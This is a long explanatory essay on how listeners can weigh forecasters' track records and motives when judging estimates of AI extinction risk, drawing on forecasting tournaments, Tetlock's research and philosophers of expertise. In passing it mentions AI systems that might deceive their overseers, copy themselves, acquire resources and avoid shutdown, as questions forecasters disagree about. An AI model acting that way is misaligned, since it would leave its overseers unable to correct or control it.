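Critics of the argument point out that an extinction estimate combines judgments about technical progress, regulation and how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI, and that no forecaster has a verified record on all of these together. The "domain experts" in this field are often people with strong opinions about a complicated subject. If listeners hold everyone to Larsen's standard, they must also stop deferring to Larsen's colleagues. A listener who still needs an estimate could reasonably start with those of good general forecasters and adjust for their mistakes about AI.

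The size of that adjustment is also in dispute. Predicting benchmark scores better than superforecasters doesn't make a person right about human extinction, because knowing how quickly scores will rise is a small part of knowing what AI will do to the world. Larsen anticipated a version of this objection and doubted that superforecasters would have done well at predicting real-world effects such as revenue, but didn't know of any systematic forecasts by them. Todd has since supplied one, in which superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This supports Larsen, but forecasting revenue is still very different from forecasting extinction, and forecasts of little change in employment and national output have held up so far.

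The critics' most serious charge is that Larsen's reasoning is circular. Larsen rejects superforecasters partly because their arguments about AI seem bad, but Larsen already held the opposite view when judging those arguments. This bases trust on agreement, which has the same drawbacks here as it did for the listeners who judged a stranger by the claim in dispute. Larsen admits to starting from personal views but denies that this is a mistake, since anyone who assesses an argument has to use their own judgment.

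That defense works for arguments a listener can check independently. It works less well for disputes over whether superintelligence resembles a new species or a new technology, because the choice of comparison nearly determines the answer.

Larsen's side has better evidence in the account of a former Metaculus employee, who reported asking superforecasters and professional forecasters about AI risk and often finding almost no awareness of the arguments for it, and no interest in them. A listener can test whether someone can describe an argument before deciding whether it is sound. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation for forecasters' skepticism. In a later project, described below, skeptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarize the worried side's arguments well, yet barely changed their views.

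The most useful test of Larsen's conclusion is whether superforecasters would have given a low figure even if the risk were high. In 2022 there had been no large-scale AI disasters and few demonstrations of dangerous behavior, and superforecasters rely heavily on both kinds of evidence. Suppose they had an 80% chance of giving a very low estimate if AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, and a 95% chance if it wasn't. A listener who initially gave the first possibility a 10% chance should then lower that to about 8.6%. These rates are guesses, but any two that are close together lead to Larsen's conclusion about extinction without assuming that superforecasters are poor thinkers.

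The same test applies to the worried experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests some people see the whole world as more fragile. If many of the experts would have given a high figure for AI in any case, their 3% is weak evidence too. So Larsen's argument is a reason to move less toward either group's estimate, and it leaves listeners relying more on the arguments themselves.

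### Good records on AI, but only on parts of it

Even the people who have forecast AI best may have track records that don't carry over to every question about AI, because the field covers several subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that their records come mostly from technical questions, which they answered well by extending steady trends and taking the results seriously even when they sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which predates the AI Futures Project.

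Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, then act as agents. He was about right on the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. He was wrong about a great surge of AI propaganda, about the internet splitting into separate ideological zones, and about AI persuasion changing people's politics. *AI 2027* was similarly wrong that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

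Nardo's list is one person's reading of two documents without probabilities attached, and a stricter grader might move some entries. The pattern still matters for extinction forecasts, because they depend not only on how capable AI becomes but also on whether governments restrict it, whether the United States and China race or negotiate, and how the public reacts to early accidents. Nardo doubts that extrapolating trends can answer these questions, and notes that the AI Futures Project leaves political responses largely outside its model. Someone who trusts the group's dates because of its technical record therefore has little reason to trust its judgment about whether people will respond in time.

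Skill can also fail to carry over when only the form of the question changes. A long-run risk estimate usually contains a conditional forecast, such as the chance that AI will escape control if it surpasses people. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasting programs about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The programs have improved since, but the experts Alexander spoke to still thought they were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Programs may fail for reasons that don't apply to people, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a forecaster who scores well on ordinary questions will do well on any question answered with a probability.

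### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

A forecaster who is accurate a year ahead may not be accurate a generation ahead, even on the same subject. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) describes excellent forecasters as having "an imperfect fit for long-term questions." There is very little evidence on how well accuracy carries over, because someone has to collect long-range forecasts and then wait to see whether they were right.

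In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022 and reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

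On nuclear weapons, specialists did clearly better than well-educated people from other fields, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear by a certain date, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just raising the alarm more often. On borders, expertise didn't help. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

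In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues looked at how quickly accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead. Their measure was the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score fell from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25 years, while the other forecasters' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

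Treisman, one of the commentators, attributed the difference to how regular the causes are. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain technology, a motive and the ability to withstand sanctions, and specialists can check these conditions for each country. Borders change for too many reasons for specialists to do the same. Expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them.

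AI extinction fits partly in each group. Computing power and test scores have grown fairly regularly, so a specialist's advantage in forecasting them might last. But nobody has seen an AI system that is more capable than people in every way, so nobody has been able to learn how regularly such systems acquire dangerous goals. A specialist could be right about the arrival of such a system and still be guessing about what happens afterward.

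The evidence from Tetlock's data is thin. It comes from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which pushed 65% of answers to zero. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects on which they thought forecasters had a chance. Forecasters succeeded on only one of the two subjects, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that this success may be a fluke.

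The 1997 group also estimated how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question more like one about extinction.

| Time allowed | Specialists in nuclear proliferation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists have the better score so far. Trusting them about 2097 because of that score makes no difference, since the two groups gave almost the same answer. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who forecasts well can't reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097. The scores from the 2022 tournament likewise didn't help anyone choose between the long-run estimates.

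The table contains a hint about which long-run answers came from a consistent way of thinking. If the risk stays constant, the specialists' 11% chance over 25 years becomes 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37%, over a century, which is close to the 40% they gave. The others' 18% becomes 55%, but they said 42%. Their answers are inconsistent unless they expected the danger to fall later, so their short-run forecast would have been a poor guide to their long-run one even if it had been accurate.

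A single rare catastrophe can also reverse forecasters' rankings. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists, who had the better actual record on the nuclear-war questions, would have had the worse one, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Superforecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI at a fraction of a percent are in the same position. Each year without extinction improves their score slightly, whether the risk is tiny or the world has been lucky.

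### A search for questions that would settle it

If existing scores can't decide between the long-run estimates, forecasters could look for new questions that would. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find such questions together. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, calls the project an adversarial collaboration. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists.

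Skeptics and people concerned about AI risk forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so severe that the human population stays tiny or desperately poor for a million years. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reason the skeptics had not raised.

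Both groups then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, preferably known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar testing group, would find that AI could autonomously copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

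The expected change is so small partly because the skeptics thought a positive finding had only about a 1% chance. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold rise is a large response to evidence, and it counts in the skeptics' favor because it means they would revise their low figure. If the finding didn't come by 2030, the concerned group would become less worried, because AI would have progressed for years without showing the abilities they feared.

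Evidence on some of the most debated topics, including near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, would not have changed either group's mind much. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, while those for the skeptics were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. For both groups, another highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers could be a sensible use of other people's knowledge, but it could also stop a whole group from changing its mind if each member waits for the others to go first.

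The groups agreed more than their headline figures suggest. The skeptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group's was 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, the death of half of humanity or a severe fall in well-being over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

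The two groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals, and was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps. Track records on questions about 2030 might favor one way of thinking over the other, but the institute leaves open how much trust that would earn for forecasts about 2100.

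METR (2025) worked with the institute on a smaller pilot with a similar aim. They asked 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters what hypothetical test results would imply about how fast AI would speed up its own development and how much that would change society. Collecting these answers in advance prevents forecasters from later deciding that they had expected a surprising result.

### When does a near-term hit count?

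A correct near-term forecast supports a long-run claim to the extent that both came from the same model of the world and rival models predicted something else. A forecast that came from a separate belief is evidence only for that belief, and one that rival models also made gives no reason to trust the forecaster's model over theirs.

Suppose a reader of the tournament's results gives equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% estimates of AI extinction risk, for an average of 1.7%. If the four AI tests are treated as a single disagreement about the pace of progress, they favored the experts by at most about 4 to 1. If each group's view of progress and its extinction estimate must be right or wrong together, the experts' weight should rise to 80% and the reader's estimate to about 2.5%. If there is only a one in four chance that they are connected in this way, the estimate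 should rise to about 1.9%. If they are unconnected, it should stay at 1.7%. Even a certain connection would therefore less than double the reader's estimate and leave it below the experts' 3%.

A listener can check whether a forecaster's near-term and long-run beliefs are connected. In the adversarial collaboration, we can divide each group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by its probability that powerful AI will arrive by 2100. Assuming there would be no AI catastrophe without powerful AI, this gives the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive. That chance is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. If powerful AI were certain to arrive by 2100, the skeptics' estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and high benchmark scores are mostly evidence about whether it will arrive.

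This calculation leaves out timing. AI that arrives in 2030 has 70 years to cause a catastrophe before 2100, while AI that arrives in 2095 has five. Rapid progress should therefore raise the skeptics' estimate above 0.13%. But they expected centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that displaces them, so forecasts about that interval would test their view much better than forecasts about exams. For example, a forecaster could predict how much authority companies and governments will give to AI systems that outperform their staff, and how often people will reverse such decisions when something goes wrong.

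Superforecasters have already changed their forecasts on the questions where the evidence is clearest. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked again, after nine months, how important AI would be by 2040. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, rates a technology of the decade, like credit cards, as 7; one of the century, like electricity, as 8; and one comparable to the rise of humans as 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, closing about half of the gap between them.

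The gap between superforecasters and experts on the arrival of artificial general intelligence has closed. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters were still more optimistic about AI's effects, with about 70% expecting its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

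None of these is an extinction estimate, and the panel isn't the same group that took part in the 2022 tournament. But the superforecasters whose 0.38% figure people cite also gave only a 1% chance, in that tournament, that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, while the experts gave 9%. If superforecasters based their low extinction figure partly on a belief that powerful AI was far away, many of them may no longer accept that reasoning. If they based it mainly on the belief that people will keep control of powerful AI, their new dates give them much less reason to revise it.

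Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree about how fast AI will improve. If AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, listeners will have good reason to prefer the project's view, because Erdil gave that outcome a much lower probability. But the project's warning that such AI might kill everyone also depends on what goals the systems have and whether people could stop them, and the dispute over dates tests neither. Someone who had correctly forecast how often new models would deceive their overseers, or whether the usual training would prevent it, would have a much more relevant record.

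## What if the forecaster founded the field or profits from the claim?

Few people have a scored track record of forecasting whether AI systems will deceive or escape their overseers. Many of the best-known commentators on these questions either developed the arguments or work for companies that build the systems. Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction. Dario Amodei also warns about AI, and he runs Anthropic, a company that sells it. Both know the subject well, but Yudkowsky has spent his career on one theory, and Amodei's company depends on investors who expect AI to be powerful.

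### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In spring 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, also took the risk seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

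The post's main evidence is a list of Yudkowsky's dramatic predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel calls the other examples more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement finding a deep insight and using little computing power to build a program that rewrites itself and soon transforms the world. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more, and AI has since needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson had also praised CYC, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer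 by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, and that he never publicly took his wrong predictions into account.

The post calls these examples "cherry-picked" and says a fuller review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. Garfinkel defended the selection, arguing that Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. After a long argument in the comments, Garfinkel said he had used the first examples that came to mind and conceded that he might drop one. He also accepted that readers could fairly call his central claim under-supported.

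Garfinkel originally planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but he gave this up because he couldn't show that these were the main beliefs at each stage. That argument would have been much stronger than a list of hand-picked misses, which can't show how often someone raises false alarms. Nobody can organize a career around more than a few predictions, so if all the ones that guided Yudkowsky's had failed, there would have been little room for cherry-picking. The list still disproves what Garfinkel kept hearing from Yudkowsky's admirers, that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good throughout.

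Someone compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay, which nobody would hold against an adult. Garfinkel replied that very few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone soon and then spend years building an organization to prevent it. The old forecast also closely resembles the current one, so it is more relevant than most youthful errors, though it is still a single forecast from 1999.

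### The price of making large claims early

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion. Ngo argued that breaking new ground is much harder than forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry." Most other thinkers have no comparable list of errors because they never made such a large claim, so listeners who only count misses will end up trusting the people who said least.

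Ngo also thought listeners should use pioneers mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously, because no one can examine every idea. By this standard Yudkowsky did extremely well. Over the following decade, the effective altruism community moved strongly toward his view of AI, and Ngo considered this better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

Garfinkel replied that originality is different from calibration. The first person to take a theory seriously while others dismiss it isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. His example was the theory that covid came from a laboratory. He wrote that by 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

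Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used pandemic prevention to show how much the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe can matter. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is only worthwhile if AI doesn't wipe it out first. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, pandemic work keeps half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard secondhand was Yudkowsky's, it keeps one ten-thousandth. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, which would still make pandemic work worth only a tenth as much as at 50%.

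Ngo answered that few decisions are so simple. Someone choosing among dozens of AI safety projects needs to know which problems are real and how they are connected, and would seldom change a decision because a forecaster was twice as confident as they should have been. This is probably true of researchers choosing a topic. But Ngo's answer doesn't help a government or charity dividing its money between AI and other dangers, because the right division depends directly on the probability.

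The comments give readers a good reason to study Yudkowsky's arguments, as Garfinkel also recommends, but not to adopt his probability. Garfinkel also doesn't show that Yudkowsky's estimate deserves the same weight as everyone else's, because he never compares the misses with what Yudkowsky got right.

There is also a general reason to expect founders to be too confident. Suppose 100 people independently consider a new danger whose real chance is 10%, and their honest estimates range from 1% to 60%. The person who says 60% starts an institute, while those who say 1% go back to their ordinary work. Even if the group is right on average, the founder's estimate will be its highest. Garfinkel similarly says that one way to be early is to be excessively confident. The same reasoning applies to people who found AI companies, since those who doubted the technology would work had less reason to start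 one.

Followers can make a founder's estimate look better supported than it is. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they judged the arguments themselves, and Garfinkel noticed that Yudkowsky's 2022 essay had a large effect even though it contained no important new arguments. Agreement from people who started out opposed is more informative. Garfinkel gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who was publicly dismissive of AI risk but later changed his mind and explained in writing why he had been wrong.

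### Ninety percent of the code

Company leaders usually forecast events that are much closer, so listeners can check their forecasts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded on March 10, 2025, Amodei said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. The first deadline was September 10, 2025, and the second was in March 2026.

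The AI Forecast Ledger grades the first forecast as a miss. Amodei disagreed in early 2026, telling Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the forecast had come true "at least at some places," including Anthropic. He also called it a very weak criterion. Some people thought he meant that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers, but an AI can write nearly every line while people still decide what to build, test it and manage the systems it runs on.

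In October 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its AI model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported. Anthropic had therefore reached the milestone within 18 months of Amodei's talk. A filing is better evidence than an interview because a company can face legal penalties if its filing misleads investors. But Anthropic was one of the most likely places for the forecast to come true, since its engineers build Claude and have strong reasons to use it.

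Amodei didn't mention Anthropic when he made the forecast, and most listeners would have taken him to mean programmers in general. In that sense, he missed the deadline. He may have met it if he meant only programmers at Anthropic, but he gave that interpretation afterward, and the evidence that Anthropic met the deadline is his own word. His forecast of "essentially all" was too hedged to score, though Anthropic's figure for September 2026, six months after that forecast's deadline, was only "over 90%."

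Todd found that company leaders' forecasts also tended to run late, but the leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months he reviewed. Reading "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. By that rule, Amodei's three to six months meant between June 2025 and September 2026. Someone who believed his forecast but allowed for a delay would have been closer to the truth about Anthropic than someone who dismissed it as hype.

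Other forecasts were also too optimistic about timing. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by AI. The Ledger also counts as a miss Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which was further off. Todd's rule describes company leaders as a group, so it may fit some of them badly.

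### Which errors can a listener correct?

A listener can correct for a forecaster who is always late by about the same amount, but not for one whose errors are unpredictable. Suppose two executives each promise five products in six months, and both take 12 months on average. A listener who has noticed this doubles the time they promise.

| Executive | Months the five products took | Typical error at face value | Typical error after doubling |
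|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 6.2 months | 1.4 months |
| Erratic | 1, 3, 6, 18, 32 | 13.1 months | 11.6 months |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error, which has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + spread²

The bias is the average gap between the forecasts and the results, and the spread is how much the results vary around their own average. Both executives have a bias of six months. Doubling the forecast times removes the bias but doesn't change the spread. The steady executive's spread is only 1.4 months, so the corrected forecasts are very useful. The erratic executive's spread is 11.6 months, and no multiplier would make those forecasts much better.

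A listener should prefer a forecaster whose errors are consistent, even if large, to one who is sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off, because a consistent bias can be corrected. But a listener needs several results to measure a bias, and results from the same period may share a single cause. Todd reviewed 18 months in which AI progress was unusually fast. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same executives' statements would have looked far too optimistic, and the right correction would have been much larger.

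Extending the correction to longer forecasts is also risky, because nobody has yet tested whether Todd's multiplier of one to three holds for forecasts measured in years. In the March 2025 talk, Amodei was 70% or 80% confident that AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. If the multiplier does hold, the corrected range is 2027 to 2037.

The *AI 2027* scenario seems to have overestimated the pace of AI progress by a fairly steady amount. The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that only to about 75% in a preliminary update in July. A reader who had used the February estimate to correct the scenario's dates wouldn't have been far off.

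Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a very different result using figures on AI's performance in daily work at OpenAI and Google. The task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times those that the companies found AI could complete with 80% success. Naam also reports that the gap has been growing, and if so, no fixed multiplier would correct it.

Both comparisons can be right because the AI Futures Project graded a mixture of test scores, revenue and computing power, while Naam looked only at real research tasks. Naam's comparison is more relevant to a reader who wants to know when AI will do real research. Naam's figures are also more credible because they come from the companies, which would gain more from announcing that AI could already do a month's work unaided.

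Yudkowsky's errors are much harder to correct than those of *AI 2027*. He expected nanotechnology and his own team's AI far too early, yet in 2022 he gave only a 16% chance to an AI Olympiad gold that arrived on time. Ngo recommends correcting Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. The idea is reasonable, but Ngo's example of cutting a 90% claim to 45% is only an illustration. With so few scored predictions, nobody can say whether to halve Yudkowsky's figures or correct them much more drastically.

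### Do insiders believe what they say?

People often suspect company leaders of saying in public what they don't believe in private. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

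Anthropic published this survey, and its employees may have guessed which answers would please the company. But most of them don't give speeches and have little to gain from exaggerating on a questionnaire. The simplest explanation is that people at AI companies expect fast progress, and Amodei's public forecasts roughly match what he and his colleagues believe.

Sincere beliefs can be biased. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and those who work there would find it unpleasant to conclude that the company is overvalued. Whether an executive exaggerates knowingly makes little difference to a listener, because the forecast will be too optimistic either way.

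The employees also know things that outsiders don't. In the same survey, 59% of the staff who answered the question said that a task well suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Some of that gap probably comes from the employees' better tools and greater practice, which would make them better informed about what AI will soon do for everyone else.

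An insider's better access to information can outweigh the bias from having a stake in the claim. Suppose a neutral outsider says "soon" about half of the milestones that do arrive soon and a quarter of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 2. An interested insider says "soon" about 95% of those that arrive soon and 40% of those that don't, a ratio of about 2.4. The insider raises more false alarms, but the insider's "soon" still deserves slightly more weight. A critic who points out a forecaster's interest therefore still has to show that the forecaster's predictions have been worse.

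Forecasts that go against a speaker's interest should count for more. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports that in September 2026 Amodei called the speed of AI's progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down." A chief executive who cared only about sales would be unlikely to ask for slower development. But the statement isn't entirely against his interest. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a slowdown that applied to every company could help one that was already ahead.

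### Reputations, contests and dishonest forecasts

Forecasters can have a motive to misreport even when they don't care what the answer is. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analyzed two such motives that push forecasts in opposite directions.

The first motive is the wish to seem well informed. Suppose the public consensus puts some AI milestone ten years away, and one forecaster has private evidence that it is two years away. If the consensus and the private evidence are equally reliable, the honest forecast is six years. Listeners who hear "six" will work out that the private evidence pointed to two, and will later judge the forecaster by how close two years was to the actual time.

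Suppose the consensus is ten and the forecaster's best guess is six. To seem well informed, the forecaster wants listeners to think their private evidence pointed to six. Someone with that evidence would honestly forecast eight, halfway between six and the consensus, so the forecaster says eight. The consensus then seems better supported than it is, and listeners move only half as far from it as the private evidence warrants. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if listeners expect this, the bias disappears but forecasts become less precise, because listeners no longer believe an exact number.

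The second motive is to win a contest. Suppose 100 commentators all privately think there is a 70% chance that AI will pass a certain test this year, and those who predict the result correctly will share a fixed amount of attention. If 99 of them say "yes," the last can expect 0.7% of the attention by saying "yes" and 30% by saying "no." The commentators will keep switching until about 70 say "yes" and 30 say "no," so the public will see them disagree even though they all believe the same thing.

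Ottaviani and Sørensen similarly show that in winner-take-all contests, forecasts differ more than the forecasters' beliefs do. Some forecasting tournaments have this problem, and so does the competition for headlines and subscribers.

Company leaders probably have one motive to forecast early dates and another to stay close to what others are saying. They compete for investors, and the one who names the earliest date may get the most money. But an executive who names absurd dates year after year will lose credibility with investors, which pulls the forecasts back toward everyone else's. If these pressures partly cancel out, that could explain Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

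Safety advocates face the same conflict. Competition for attention favors high estimates of the risk because frightening numbers get noticed. But Garfinkel notes that very high estimates lead some people to dismiss the whole subject, and that people who express uncertainty are often taken more seriously. An advocate who privately thinks the risk is 40% therefore has a reason to tell a politician 10%. Garfinkel thinks no one should do this and considers dishonesty about risk corrosive.

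If a motive to raise alarm biases forecasts, people who worry about AI should also overestimate how fast it improves. In January 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time were about five hours. Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, though that measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts "much too conservative." She reported underestimating progress, the opposite of what a motive for alarm would produce. Her median was only a little above the long-run trend, which is closer to what caution about her reputation would produce.

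People who make a living as skeptics also have a stake in their claims. Readers who subscribe to a newsletter because it says AI is a bubble may leave if it stops saying so, and complete dismissals attract more attention than partial ones. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known skeptics, predicted for 2025 that no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* counts this as correct. Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast about mathematics was wrong. Two examples can't show a pattern, but the correct prediction had a number and a deadline, which make exaggeration easier to notice.

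## How can a non-expert combine reputation with the argument?

A listener can know a forecaster's record, motives and argument and still have no single probability to act on. The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked on an easier version of this problem, which is how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

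- the arguments the experts give, and how they reply to each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson can't tell whether most of what experts say to each other is true, which is why Goldman calls such statements esoteric, but can still watch how the argument goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other rarely manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and fluency, because a coached witness can show them too. In the dispute over the *AI 2027* simulation, someone who couldn't read the code could still have checked which of titotal's objections the forecasters answered.

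Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because examiners award it to people who have learned what the examiners consider fundamental. This works well for settled subjects. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other specialists think its holder understands the field. But the specialists' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was decades too late, so their approval is poor evidence that someone can forecast such advances.

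As evidence that interests can matter, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Both sides in arguments about AI have interests, so this kind of evidence seldom helps a non-expert choose between them. Goldman also notes that a whole field can share a bias, perhaps because its members compete with other fields for money, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect.

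Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. He argues that laypeople can check them even in fields where they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because a question that is hard at one time can become easy later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. The Olympiad question was hard to answer in 2022 and easy in July 2025. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for others, including people they have trained. Relying on such endorsements is reasonable for doctors but riskier for AI forecasters, because nobody has shown that a good forecaster's students or friends forecast well.

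### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman about what laypeople can do. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can judge scientists' claims about global warming by judging the scientists on four criteria.

Expertise rises from laypeople to scientists in other fields, then to active researchers and leaders in the field. Honesty means having no record of plagiarism, of misrepresenting opponents or of serious conflicts of interest. Responsibility means sharing data, submitting work to other specialists and answering their objections. If the experts who pass these tests agree, the layperson should accept their view, and otherwise suspend judgment until they do.

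Anderson's example of irresponsibility is a man who says there are no fossils showing the change from one species to another. A paleontologist describes a series of such fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered the evidence.

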